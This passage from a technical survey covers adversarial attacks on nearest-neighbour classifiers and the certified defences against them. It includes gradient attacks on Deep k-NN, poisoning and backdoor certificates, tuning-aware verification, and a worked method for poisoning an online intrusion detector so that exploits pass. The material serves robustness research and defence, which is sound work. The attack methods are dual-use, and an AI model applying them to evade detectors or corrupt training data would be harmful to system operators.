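Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt Deep k-NN with four layers and k = 75 and attacked 9,250 test digits. They compared their attack with the earlier first-layer attack and with moving each digit in a straight line towards the average image of another class. The last two columns include only successful attacks.

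| Attack | Accuracy | Mean l2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.664 |
| Towards a class mean | 13.13% | 4.408 | 0.017 |
| First layer, l-infinity budget 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 | 0.081 |
| All layers, l-infinity budget 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 | 0.104 |
| First layer, l2 penalty | 16.02% | 3.459 | 0.019 |
| All layers, l2 penalty | 0.00% | 2.164 | 0.048 |
| First layer, l2 budget about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.435 | 0.139 |
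| All layers, l2 budget about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.375 | 0.376 |

At an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the new attack fooled Deep k-NN on more than four in five digits, although the first-layer attack had made it look robust. At 0.3, its accuracy under the new attack fell to zero. The images that fooled it typically still had neighbours of the correct class in the first layer, but almost all their neighbours in the last layer belonged to the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel had predicted this disagreement between layers, and it explains why credibility was usually low.

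Most adversarial digits had a credibility below 0.1, so a defender could try rejecting everything below that level. This would reduce accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST, and still let through 28% of the adversarial digits at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. Some loss of accuracy is inherent in conformal prediction, where a cut-off of 0.1 can be expected to reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs. With an l2 budget of about 3.5, the average credibility of the adversarial digits rose to 0.376, even though the attack was not designed to raise it.

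Some of the altered digits also look different to people. Sitawarin and Wagner point out 4s that resemble 9s because their open tops have closed, and a 3 that is close to an 8. In another case, the attack faded the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. This happened mainly with l2 attacks, which can concentrate the change in a few pixels. The l-infinity attacks usually spread the change thinly over the whole image and left the digit recognisable.

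Papernot and Frosst (2019) replied in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that an attack on Deep k-NN succeeds only if the wrong label also has high credibility, so the fall in accuracy did not establish how robust the method was. They also suggested that the attack was easier because it always targeted the closest wrong class, which produces ambiguous digits with low scores. The first objection is fair, since Deep k-NN was supposed to flag bad inputs as well as classify them. But it does not show that the credibility score works as a filter, because the losses at a cut-off of 0.1 already take credibility into account.

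### Stronger attacks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, learned a surrogate instead of defining one by hand. They trained a small one-layer network to predict what share of an input's neighbours belongs to each class, then ran the standard gradient attacks on it. The shares show how close the vote was, and a vote of 40 to 35 is much easier to overturn than one of 75 to 0. Training on the winning label alone would have made the network imitate the original classifier without this information.

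With this surrogate, the basic iterative method reduced Deep k-NN's accuracy on MNIST to 6.0%, compared with 16.8% when it attacked the network directly. On house numbers, the corresponding figures were 10.2% and 17.9%. The adversarial digits also had an average credibility of 0.461 at a mean l2 change of 3.0, more than four times that of the 2019 sigmoid attack at an l-infinity budget of 0.2. In one test, a credibility cut-off of 0.5 rejected 71% of the adversarial digits but also 48% of the ordinary ones.

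Sitawarin and Wagner improved their attack in their 2020 paper. They replaced the sigmoid, which gives little guidance far from the threshold because it flattens out there. The new function is zero once a guide sample is on the desired side of the threshold and otherwise grows with the squared distance. They also recalculated the threshold and the guide samples every 20 steps, because both become outdated as the image moves. Half the guide samples now came from the correct class, and the attack pushed the image away from them. To avoid getting stuck, they repeated the search from several starting points, including nearby images of other classes.

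The table shows the mean l2 change needed to fool each classifier on 100 MNIST digits. "Single-layer" means k-NN on the last convolutional layer only. The web-search design is a small version of a defence described below. Adversarial training here means training the network on images altered by an l2 distance of at most 3.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
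| Deep k-NN | 98.77% | 1.993 | 1.754 |
| Deep k-NN, adversarial training | 97.73% | 2.679 | 2.463 |
| Single-layer k-NN | 99.10% | 2.096 | 1.518 |
| Single-layer k-NN, adversarial training | 98.71% | 2.935 | 2.299 |
| Web-search design | 98.38% | 2.006 | 1.261 |
| Web-search design, adversarial training | 96.80% | 2.699 | 2.398 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a mean change of 1.397 to fool the ordinary network without any neighbours, and 2.826 to fool the adversarially trained one. Deep k-NN therefore made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool. But no neighbour-based classifier matched adversarial training alone, although single-layer k-NN had appeared to do so under the weaker 2019 attack.

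The credibility score did better in this study. The attack needed a mean change of 3.39 to produce adversarial digits with a credibility of at least 0.275, and 4.03 to reach the maximum credibility. Changes of this size are clearly visible and add features of the wrong class to the digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter for l2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove them wrong. The AdvKNN results suggest that the warning was justified, because AdvKNN's digits had reached a higher average credibility with a smaller change.

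### Attack and defence on colour images

MNIST is an easy test, and Ren Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved to colour photographs in *ASK*, short for adversarial soft k-nearest neighbour. For each class c, they take the input's K nearest training images of that class at a given layer, average their similarities to the altered input, and call the exponential of this average S(c). If the true class is y, the ASK loss is

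−log(S(y) / Σ S(c)),

where the sum runs over all classes. The loss is small when the input is much closer to its own class than to any other. The attacker maximises it, summed over the layers with a weight for each. Unlike the sigmoid attack, this does not require choosing one wrong class in advance.

Deep k-NN was tested on two layers of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The ASK attack left 41.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 54.1% for AdvKNN and 54.9% for the 2019 sigmoid attack. The comparison did not include the 2020 version of the sigmoid attack. The attacker does not need to know exactly which layers the defender uses. When Deep k-NN used only one of the two layers, an attack aimed at both left 38.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 35.1% for an attack aimed at that layer alone.

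Agreement among neighbours did indicate which images were hard to attack. All 50 nearest neighbours belonged to a single class for 87% of the images on which the attack failed, but for only 23% of those on which it succeeded.

The same loss can also be used as a defence. During training, Ren Wang and colleagues generated one adversarial image to cause an error in the network's output and another to maximise the ASK loss, then adjusted the network to reduce both errors. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this raised Deep k-NN's accuracy under the ASK attack from 41.0% to 45.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 34.5% to 35.8% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The network's own accuracy rose more, from 31.7% to 40.4% on CIFAR-10 under a standard gradient attack. These improvements are useful, but more than half of the attacked images were still misclassified in each of these tests.

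### Searching billions of web images

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) tried neighbour search on a much larger scale in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*. They assumed that an adversarial change moves an image away from the region of natural images. Their defence finds the image's nearest neighbours in a database of about 50 billion web images, then classifies the neighbours instead of the image and combines the predictions. Searching with features from early network layers made the defence more robust but less accurate than searching with features from later layers.

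The defence worked against black-box attacks and "grey-box" attacks, which target the underlying network without taking the search into account. These tests have the same weakness as the first tests of Deep k-NN. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method is ineffective when the attacker knows about the defence or the database.

The small MNIST version in the 2020 comparison was easier to fool than the network without the defence, at 1.261 against 1.397. Sitawarin and Wagner did not conclude that the full system must fail, because they had not tested it on ImageNet or with a database of that size. A larger database makes a natural image more likely to have a good match, but it does not stop an attacker from moving the image's representation towards matches of another class.

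### How far a small change moves the features

In all these attacks the neighbour rule works correctly. The altered image's representation lies among those of training images from the wrong class, because the network has turned a small change in pixels into a large change in features. An l2 change of 1 moves the input by exactly 1 when k-NN measures distance on raw pixels, but can move it much further when k-NN uses a network's features.

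In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) measured this magnification on a thousand MNIST digits as the largest factor by which a tiny pixel change can grow by the third layer. The average was 26.2 for an ordinary network, 1.8 for one trained on l2 adversarial examples, and 1.5 for an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images without labels. With k-NN on these features, their attack needed mean changes of 2.11, 3.04 and 3.07 respectively. But low magnification is not enough to make k-NN robust. A variational autoencoder, a related network, had a factor of only 2.1, yet k-NN on its features was no more robust than k-NN on the ordinary network's features.

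Features that separate the classes neatly can be especially easy to move. A network trained to cluster each class tightly gave the most accurate k-NN on ordinary digits, at 99.4%, but it had the highest magnification, 37.8. Attacks on it needed a mean change of only 1.71. Papernot and Frosst had found that the opposite approach, mixing the classes in the hidden layers and separating them only at the output, improved Deep k-NN's neighbour search and made unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise.

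The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10. Adding k-NN to an ordinary network reduced the mean change needed to fool it from 0.21 to 0.14. On an adversarially trained network, k-NN raised this mean from 1.24 to 2.30 and lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point. This apparent gain depends on the strength of the attack. On MNIST, a similar but smaller advantage for k-NN disappeared in the 2020 tests, which also used a smaller k. The gradient attack had difficulty finding any adversarial digits for a network trained on l-infinity adversarial examples, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels fooled the same network with a mean change of about 2.0 on 100 digits.

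A certificate avoids this dependence on the attack, provided that the network magnifies input changes by no more than a known factor. Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder whose encoding layers never increase the distance between two inputs, then applied the triangle-inequality certificate for 1-NN to the features. A pixel change moves the features by no more than its own size, so the radius certified for the features also holds for the pixels.

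Using the first layer, they certified 80.0% of test digits against l2 changes of up to 0.5. But 1-NN on the raw pixels certified 81.0%, and its accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points lower. In the deepest layer they tested, the certified share fell to 26.7%. The network could not magnify the attacker's change, but it shrank the distances between the classes, which reduced the certified radius.

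## Poisoned training sets and guarantees from the neighbours' vote

The attacks in the previous sections changed an input but not the stored examples. An attacker who can add to the training set has an easier task, at least against 1-NN, because one mislabelled point beside the target is enough to change the target's predicted label. A vote among many neighbours limits the influence of any one point, and the vote count can be used to calculate how many poisoned points could be added without changing the prediction.

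### One point, many targets

Each target of an attack on 1-NN is at the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its nearest neighbour. Adding a mislabelled point anywhere inside the ball flips the prediction. On the sheet of paper from the first section, the query at (1, 1) is 1.41 units from its nearest stored point, which is red. A second query at (1, 4) is 2.24 units from its nearest stored point, also red. The two balls overlap, and a single blue point in the overlap, such as one at (1, 2), turns both queries blue.

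Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for the spot inside the most targets' balls. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker inserts only one point. Their algorithm searches for overlapping pairs of balls, then triples, and so on, and returns the best spot it has found when time runs out. For larger k, the attacker may need several copies of the point to flip a target, but never more than half of k, rounded up.

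Inserting ten images into a 1-NN classifier's training set of 10,000 MNIST images changed the predicted labels of more than half of the 50 chosen targets. The attacker could pick any feature values, so the inserted images did not have to look like digits.

The attack works better in high dimensions. Among random points, one inserted point flipped an average of 2.7 targets out of ten in two dimensions and all ten in 32 dimensions. This suggests defending by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. Cutting MNIST to 32 dimensions reduced the attacker's success by 26% for one inserted image and by 12% for 20, while the ordinary error rose only from 10.2% to 10.3%. On sensor recordings of human activities, the same cut reduced the attacker's success by 8% to 11% and raised the error from 8.7% to 11.1%. The gains are modest, and the defence provides no guarantee.

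### How many poisoned points a vote can withstand

A larger k protects well against accidental labelling errors. *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) shows that if random errors affect all classes equally, k-NN converges as fast as it would with clean labels, whereas 1-NN does not converge to the best classifier. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a vote among 100 neighbours contains about ten wrong labels. But an attacker targeting one input can place 30 mislabelled points right beside it, using only 0.05% of a training set of 60,000.

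Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that the vote itself certifies how many inserted points cannot change the prediction. Suppose 80 of an input's 100 nearest neighbours vote red and 20 vote blue. An inserted blue point can replace a red neighbour, which makes the vote 79 to 21. After 29 insertions the vote is still at least 51 to 49 for red, so the prediction stays the same, but a thirtieth can produce a tie.

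In general, if the leading label has s votes and the runner-up has s′, the prediction survives any

⌈(s − s′ + t) / 2⌉ − 1

changes to the training set. The brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if the classifier resolves ties in favour of the leading label and 0 otherwise. The formula also covers removed and altered points, because no single change can replace more than one of the k voters.

The certificate assumes the worst case, in which every inserted point displaces a neighbour that isn't blue. But an insertion displaces the farthest of the 100 neighbours, which may well be blue. If the 20 blue neighbours were the farthest, the first 20 insertions would only replace blue votes with blue votes, and the attacker would need 50 insertions for a tie.

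A defender usually has only the data that an attacker may already have poisoned. The certificate still works on this data. If the attacker made at most 29 changes, reversing them also takes at most 29 changes, which is too few to overturn a vote of 80 to 20. So if the received data gives that vote, the clean data would have given the same label.

Jia and colleagues also studied a rule that counts every training point within a fixed radius of the input. An insertion adds a blue vote without removing a red one, so the margin shrinks by only one, and 59 insertions cannot overturn a vote of 80 red to 20 blue. However, an attacker who can alter existing points can relabel a red voter as blue, which shrinks the margin by two. The general certificate allows for such changes, so it stays at 29. The rule is also weaker for isolated inputs, which may have hardly any voters within the radius.

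### Certifying several inputs together

An attacker may be able to make the classifier mislabel either of two inputs but not both at once. Certificates for single inputs would count both as misclassified. For the fixed-radius rule, Jia and colleagues derived a joint certificate that covers a group of inputs with different predicted labels.

Suppose the classifier labels one digit a 3 and another a 5, 8 is the runner-up for both, and both margins are 60. The attacker can make 35 changes. In the worst case, each change puts a new 8 within the radius of both digits, which reduces both margins to 25. To reach a tie on both digits, the same changes must also remove 25 of the 3s that vote on the first and 25 of the 5s that vote on the second. No training point is both a 3 and a 5, so changing both predictions takes about 50 removals. The attacker can make only 35, so at least one prediction must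 stay the same.

This argument fails for k-NN because one inserted 8 can push a 3 out of the first neighbourhood and a 5 out of the second.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker adds training images that contain a trigger, such as a small white square, and labels them with a chosen class. The attacker wants the classifier to assign that class to any input containing the trigger and to label ordinary inputs as usual.

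The vote margin also gives a guarantee against this attack. The defender adds the square to a test image and counts the votes of the altered image's neighbours. If the correct label still leads by 80 to 20, no backdoor that relies on 29 or fewer poisoned points can work on that image. Jia and colleagues used squares of 5 by 5 pixels on MNIST and 10 by 10 on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy was about the same as without a trigger, because the squares rarely changed the clean classifier's prediction. This result holds only for the triggers they tested. A larger or better-designed trigger could give the image different neighbours, and ruling that out would also require a certificate against changed inputs.

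### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues described each image by its histogram of oriented gradients, which records the directions of the edges in each part of the picture, and compared images by Manhattan distance. They avoided features from a pre-trained network, because an attacker could have poisoned that network too. For k-NN they set k to 5,000.

They compared the two neighbour rules with two other defences that rely on votes. Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of the training data. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) splits the data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. In bagging, one altered training point can corrupt every classifier whose sample includes it. In DPA it can corrupt two, because a point's content determines which part it belongs to, and altering the point may move it from one part to another.

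To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the methods until all had similar accuracy without an attack. On MNIST, bagging therefore used samples of only 20 images, and DPA split the training set into 2,500 parts of 24 images each. They report that, against an attacker who could change any 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the fixed-radius rule's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's.

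Joint certification alone improved the fixed-radius result by 15.1%, so much of the lead over bagging came from a better way of counting the attacker's options. That advantage did not last, because *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective certificate for DPA, in which one attack budget must cover all the test inputs.

A large k lowers accuracy, but certifying many changes requires one. To certify 1,000 changes, the leading label must be about 2,000 votes ahead, so k must be at least 2,000. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so with k = 5,000 the vote on an image is unanimous only if its nearest neighbours are all the images of one class. In the experiments, a smaller k gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned points grew.

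Better features can raise certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues also extracted features with CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, this improved the certified accuracy of k-NN by 43.0%. The guarantee then holds only if nobody has poisoned CLIP.

### When the attacker can change k

The vote-margin certificate treats k as fixed, but many users choose it by cross-validation on the training data, so poisoned points can change which k they choose. These users split the data into, say, ten parts, predict the labels in each part from the other nine, and keep the k that gives the fewest errors.

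Suppose an input's three nearest neighbours are two stars and a triangle, and the next two are both triangles. The classifier predicts a star with k = 3 and a triangle with k = 5. A few poisoned points far from the input could change the label by making cross-validation choose 5 instead of 3, even though all five neighbours are genuine. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call this indirect influence, and describe the approach of Jia and colleagues as unsound because it checks only for poison near the input. The theorem is correct for a fixed k but does not apply if the attacker influenced the choice of k, so a defender who relies on it should fix k in advance or tune it on trusted data.

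Testing every possibility directly takes too long. The Iris data set has 135 training examples, and there are 410,175 ways to remove one, two or three of them. Each would require a new round of cross-validation.

In *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Wang and Wang (2022) avoid exhaustive testing by computing, for each candidate k, the lowest and highest cross-validation error that the clean data could have produced. Suppose the range is 4–6% for k = 3, 5–8% for k = 5 and 7–9% for k = 7. Since the error for k = 3 is at most 6%, k = 7 cannot be the best choice, but k = 3 and k = 5 both could be. The method certifies a prediction only if it is the same for every remaining k. With up to two poisoned points on Iris, this took one second, compared with 4,770 seconds for the exhaustive test.

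The method assumes that the attacker only inserted points, so removing them would leave the clean data. This allows a more precise check of the vote, because the points that would replace the removed voters are already in the data. Suppose the nearest 100 neighbours vote 80 red to 20 blue, and the next 40 vote 32 red to 8 blue. Even if 40 of the red voters were poison, removing them would leave 72 red and 28 blue among the nearest 100, so the label would still be red. The general vote-margin formula guarantees the label against at most 29 poisoned points, because it assumes that every replacement votes for the runner-up.

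A failed certificate leaves open whether an attack is possible. The 2023 method tries to settle these cases by finding a set of points whose removal changes the label:

1. For every candidate k, check whether the prediction survives the removal of as many leading votes as the attacker could have inserted. If it does, and all candidates give the same label, certify the prediction.
2. Otherwise, compute how many of the input's neighbours must go before the label can change, and consider only removals that include at least that many.
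3. For each of these removals, update the earlier cross-validation results, find the new k and predict again. If the label changes, the prediction is not robust.

The table shows the results on six data sets. The vote-margin column gives the share of inputs that Jia and colleagues' certificate covers, ignoring the effect of tuning.

| Data set | Possible poisoned points | Vote margin: certified | 2023 method: certified | 2023 method: shown not robust |
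|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 0% | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 16 | 0% | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| Human activity | 97 | 0% | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letters | 190 | 0% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 180 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 10.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% |

The 2022 method had already certified 75.0% of inputs on MNIST and 36.0% on CIFAR-10, so almost all of the newer method's gain comes from showing that the remaining predictions are not robust. The newer method is slower, averaging 47 seconds per MNIST digit and more than nine minutes per CIFAR-10 image, while the older methods take about a second.

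Results on the letters are poor because the training set has only about 19,000 examples for 26 classes, so 190 poisoned points amount to a quarter of a class. A prediction that is not robust may still be correct, but the data cannot guarantee it with that many points in doubt.

### Data known to be inconsistent

Sometimes a defender knows which entries are doubtful because they contradict each other. In *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Fan and Koutris (2022) studied tables that break rules of the form "rows that agree in column A must agree in column B". A repair deletes just enough rows to satisfy the rules. A table may have many repairs, and a prediction is certain if the classifier gives the same label with every one of them.

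In their example, a table of six rows contains two conflicting pairs. Deleting one row from each pair gives four possible repairs. With k = 3, two of the input's three nearest neighbours have the label 0 in every repair, so the prediction is certain even though nobody knows which rows are wrong.

Realistic tables have too many repairs to list, and the difficulty of deciding whether a prediction is certain depends on the rules. Each rule has a set of columns that must agree before it applies. A polynomial-time algorithm exists if the rules are equivalent to a collection in which, for any two rules, one of these sets contains the other. Otherwise the problem is coNP-complete even for k = 1, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems. It is hard, for example, when columns A and B each determine column C. Uncertain labels do not change which cases are hard.

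This approach requires no limit on the number of wrong rows, but the errors must show up as contradictions, and a careful attacker would insert rows that break no rule.

### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partition methods such as DPA as the state of the art in certified defence against poisoning. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to graphs, where data points depend on one another, by placing each edge or label in exactly one part, so changing one edge or label can affect only one classifier.

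DPA's usual certificate assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a classifier's vote, so it can never guarantee that 1,000 classifiers will withstand more than 500 changes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead computed how many changes each classifier can withstand. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed that an ensemble of only ten classifiers would withstand a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 classifiers of the same type. These classifiers were strongly regularised, which limits how closely they follow individual labels. With very weak regularisation, more classifiers gave better guarantees.

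They also certified a single model trained on all the data. For a very wide neural network with strong regularisation and two classes, the prediction reduces to a vote of all the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the input. The k-NN vote has the same form, with a weight of 1 for the k nearest points and 0 for the rest. Flipping a label shifts the total by twice its weight, so the best attack flips the heaviest supporting labels first. Counting the flips needed to change the prediction gives an exact certificate. By the same reasoning, the vote-margin certificate is exact for changed labels when k is fixed, because the attacker can relabel 30 of the 80 red voters and reach a tie.

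A ten-class version still certified some CIFAR-10 images against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1,000 changes in Jia and colleagues' MNIST experiments, because their attacker could also alter images and insert new ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues assume that the images and the features computed from them are genuine. Their certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

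With very few labelled examples, no label can win by a large margin. If there are ten images per class, the leading label can be at most ten votes ahead, so the k-NN certificate covers at most five changes. Partitioning such a small set leaves each classifier with almost no training data.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeFCert for this situation. LeFCert uses CLIP to compare an input with each class's example images and with a text description of the class. For the images, it drops the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. If the distances are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the average is 4, and an attacker who replaces one image can move it only to between 3 and 5. The prediction is certified if the predicted class still wins when all such averages take their worst possible values.

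Without an attack, LeFCert was right 98% of the time on CIFAR-FS, a few-example version of a standard image collection, with five classes and ten images of each. An earlier method that used similar averages but no text reached 88%, and k-NN reached 80%. When one attack had to cover many test images at once, a collective version of LeFCert certified 94% of them against four poisoned examples, compared with 37% for the earlier method. The text helps partly because the attacker in this threat model cannot change it. The certificate also assumes that CLIP is trustworthy, as Jia and colleagues did when they used its features for k-NN.

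## Shifting the centre of an online intrusion detector

Every point added to an average moves it a little, whereas poisoned points change the result of a vote among neighbours only when there are enough of them to overcome its margin. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, calculated how far an attacker can move the average inside an intrusion detector that keeps learning while it runs. Their later paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), added a defence and more experiments.

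### A detector that follows the traffic

The detector represents each web request as a point and keeps the average, or centroid, of the requests it has accepted. It flags any new request that lies more than a distance r from the centroid. It needs no labelled attacks, so it can catch exploits that nobody has seen before. It also takes little computation, since each request requires only one distance.

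Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the applications in use, so the detector has to keep updating. It adds every request it accepts to the average and discards every request it flags. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and a rule that adjusted it automatically would give attackers something else to poison.

The attacker has an exploit that lies outside the ball of radius r and wants the detector to accept it. They cannot alter stored data, but they can send requests. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current centroid, which is plausible because anyone who can watch traffic to the same server can estimate it. Requests outside the ball do not move the centroid. The most effective request lies on the edge of the ball, on the line from the centroid to the exploit. When the centroid moves, the edge moves too, so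 the attacker can place the next request slightly closer to the exploit.

### How forgetting changes the cost

Suppose the detector starts with n genuine points and never forgets any. The first attack point is r away from the average of n points, so it moves the average by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m attack points, the total drift is

r · (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)) ≈ r ln(1 + m/n).

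To move the centroid by D radii, the attacker therefore needs about n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 100, moving it one radius takes about 172 points, and moving it three radii takes about 1,909. The number of points grows exponentially with distance because each attack point joins the average, so later points move the centroid less. Nelson and Joseph proved this in 2006, and the attack has since become a textbook example in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019).

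A detector that never discards old requests also stops adapting, since a new request has almost no weight once the detector has stored a million others. Practical detectors keep the effective number of points fixed at n by dropping something whenever they accept a new request. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for what to drop.

The simplest rule removes one point's worth of the current average when a new point arrives, which moves the centroid 1/n of the way to the new point. Every attack point moves the centroid by r/n, no matter how many came before. The drift after m points is rm/n, so the number of attack points needed grows only in proportion to the distance. Dropping a random stored point has the same effect on average.

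Dropping the oldest point is worse, because the detector discards only genuine points until the n original points are gone. The table gives the number of attack points needed with n = 100, ignoring the scatter of the genuine points.

| What the detector drops | One radius | Three radii |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 172 | 1,909 |
| A share of the average, or a random point | 100 | 300 |
| The oldest point | 70 | 169 |

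The fourth rule drops the stored point nearest to the new one. An attack point therefore tends to replace an earlier attack point close by, and the centroid hardly moves. To get round this, the attacker searches each stored point's Voronoi cell for the spot inside the ball that lies furthest ahead of the stored point in the direction of the exploit. They then send a request that lands on the best of these spots. The cell walls give the same linear constraints as in the exact attack on 1-NN, and the ball adds one quadratic constraint, which standard solvers can handle.

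In simulations with 100 normally distributed points, the drift under this rule was again linear. In two dimensions, it was about as slow as with a detector that never discards old points. It became faster as the number of dimensions grew, and in 100 dimensions it was faster than under the simple averaging rule. The cells are larger in high dimensions, so the attacker can place a new point further from the one it replaces.

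Forgetting has one advantage for the defender, because it also removes the poison. If the attack stops and the detector still accepts genuine traffic, the averaging rule with n = 100 halves the drift after about 69 genuine requests. A detector that never forgets and has taken in 172 attack points on top of its original 100 needs 272 to do the same. *METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that replays old scenarios to avoid forgetting them, and acknowledges that this makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning.

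### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has sent all the traffic. On a working server, genuine requests arrive as well and pull the centroid back. Suppose each request comes from the attacker with probability v, and that the centroid has already drifted by D radii. An attack point lands one radius ahead of the centroid. A genuine point lands, on average, at the original centre, D radii behind it. The two effects balance when

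v · 1 = (1 − v) · D, or D = v/(1 − v).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore shift the centroid by only 0.053 radii on average, however long they continue. With 20% the limit is 0.25 radii, and with 50% it is one radius. The forgetting rule affects how quickly the centroid approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. At v = 5% and n = 100, the averaging rule reaches 95% of the limit after about 314 requests, of which the attacker sends about 16. A detector that never forgets takes about 2,240 requests to reach the same point.

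This is a much stronger guarantee than an exponential cost, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The initial data are clean, and genuine traffic stays centred on the original average. A detector that needs updating is one whose traffic does not stay put, so this can hold only over short periods.
- Attack requests arrive at a constant rate. An attacker who sends them all at night, when the server is quiet, may control most of the traffic for a few hours. With n = 100, a run of 20 attack points moves the centroid by 0.2 radii.
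- The window is large. The limit applies to the expected drift, and the attacker needs the centroid to come close enough only once. For v = 5%, the theorem allows a standard deviation of up to 0.075 radii with n = 100, which is more than the drift itself, and 0.024 with n = 1,000.
- The detector accepts every genuine request, even after the centroid has moved.

The last assumption can fail in a way that helps the attacker. As the ball moves, genuine requests on the far side fall outside it, and the detector stops learning from them. The attacker's share of the accepted requests then rises, which moves the ball further. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that returns to a safe state whenever it rejects more than a fraction α of genuine requests. If genuine traffic is also symmetric along the direction of the attack, the expected drift cannot exceed

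(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the ideal 0.053.

### Tests with web traffic and 20 exploits

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to a web server at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin and drew 2,950 of them at random. For the attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains and scaled the resulting vectors to the same length.

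An attacker has to send a request rather than a point in feature space. Finding the request that best matches a given set of byte sequences is NP-hard, so Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of genuine requests. The joined text can go in the body of a request type that needs no body, or in an unfamiliar header, because the server ignores both. The resulting requests can be long, which might attract attention.

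The detector held 250 requests, used the nearest-point rule, and had a radius that gave a false alarm rate of 0.1%. When the attacker controlled all the traffic, all 20 exploits got through after the attacker had sent roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the number the detector held. The centre drifted about half as fast as the averaging rule would allow, probably because of the approximations.

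The attack needed so few requests because the exploits were only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball. Setting v/(1 − v) equal to this distance gives the critical share, below which the expected drift does not reach the exploit. This share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% and was above 13% for 15 of the 20 exploits. Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with the nearest and furthest exploits, using the averaging rule.

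| Exploit | Distance from the edge | Critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 5%, 10%, 14% | 16% |

The formula predicted the outcome well in both cases. However, the genuine requests in these simulations came from a fixed pool, so the test did not include the gradual changes in traffic that make updating necessary. The critical shares also assume that the detector rejects no genuine requests. Allowing for a 0.5% rejection rate lowers the guaranteed shares to about 5.0% and 14.8%.

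How hard it is for an attacker to generate 5% to 15% of the traffic depends on how busy the site is. Kloft and Laskov argue that it would be very expensive on a busy site. On a server that gets 1,000 requests a day, an attacker would need fewer than 200 requests.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) objects that when a detector first applies a nonlinear transformation to the data, the optimal attack point lies in the transformed space, and an attacker, who can send only real inputs, has no practical way to reach it. This makes the attack harder to carry out than the theory suggests, but the limit on the drift still holds, since a guarantee against an attacker who can reach any point also covers one who cannot. The web experiments used no such transformation.

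### Defences

A larger window slows the drift in proportion to its size, but it also makes the detector adapt more slowly. Kloft and Laskov mainly recommend monitoring the false alarm rate and turning off learning if it passes a threshold. In their tests, a threshold of 0.5% was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. To estimate the rate reliably, they suggest caching new requests, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from them only after checking the rate. The delay also makes a short burst at night less useful to an attacker, if the detector then learns from the whole day's traffic in mixed order.

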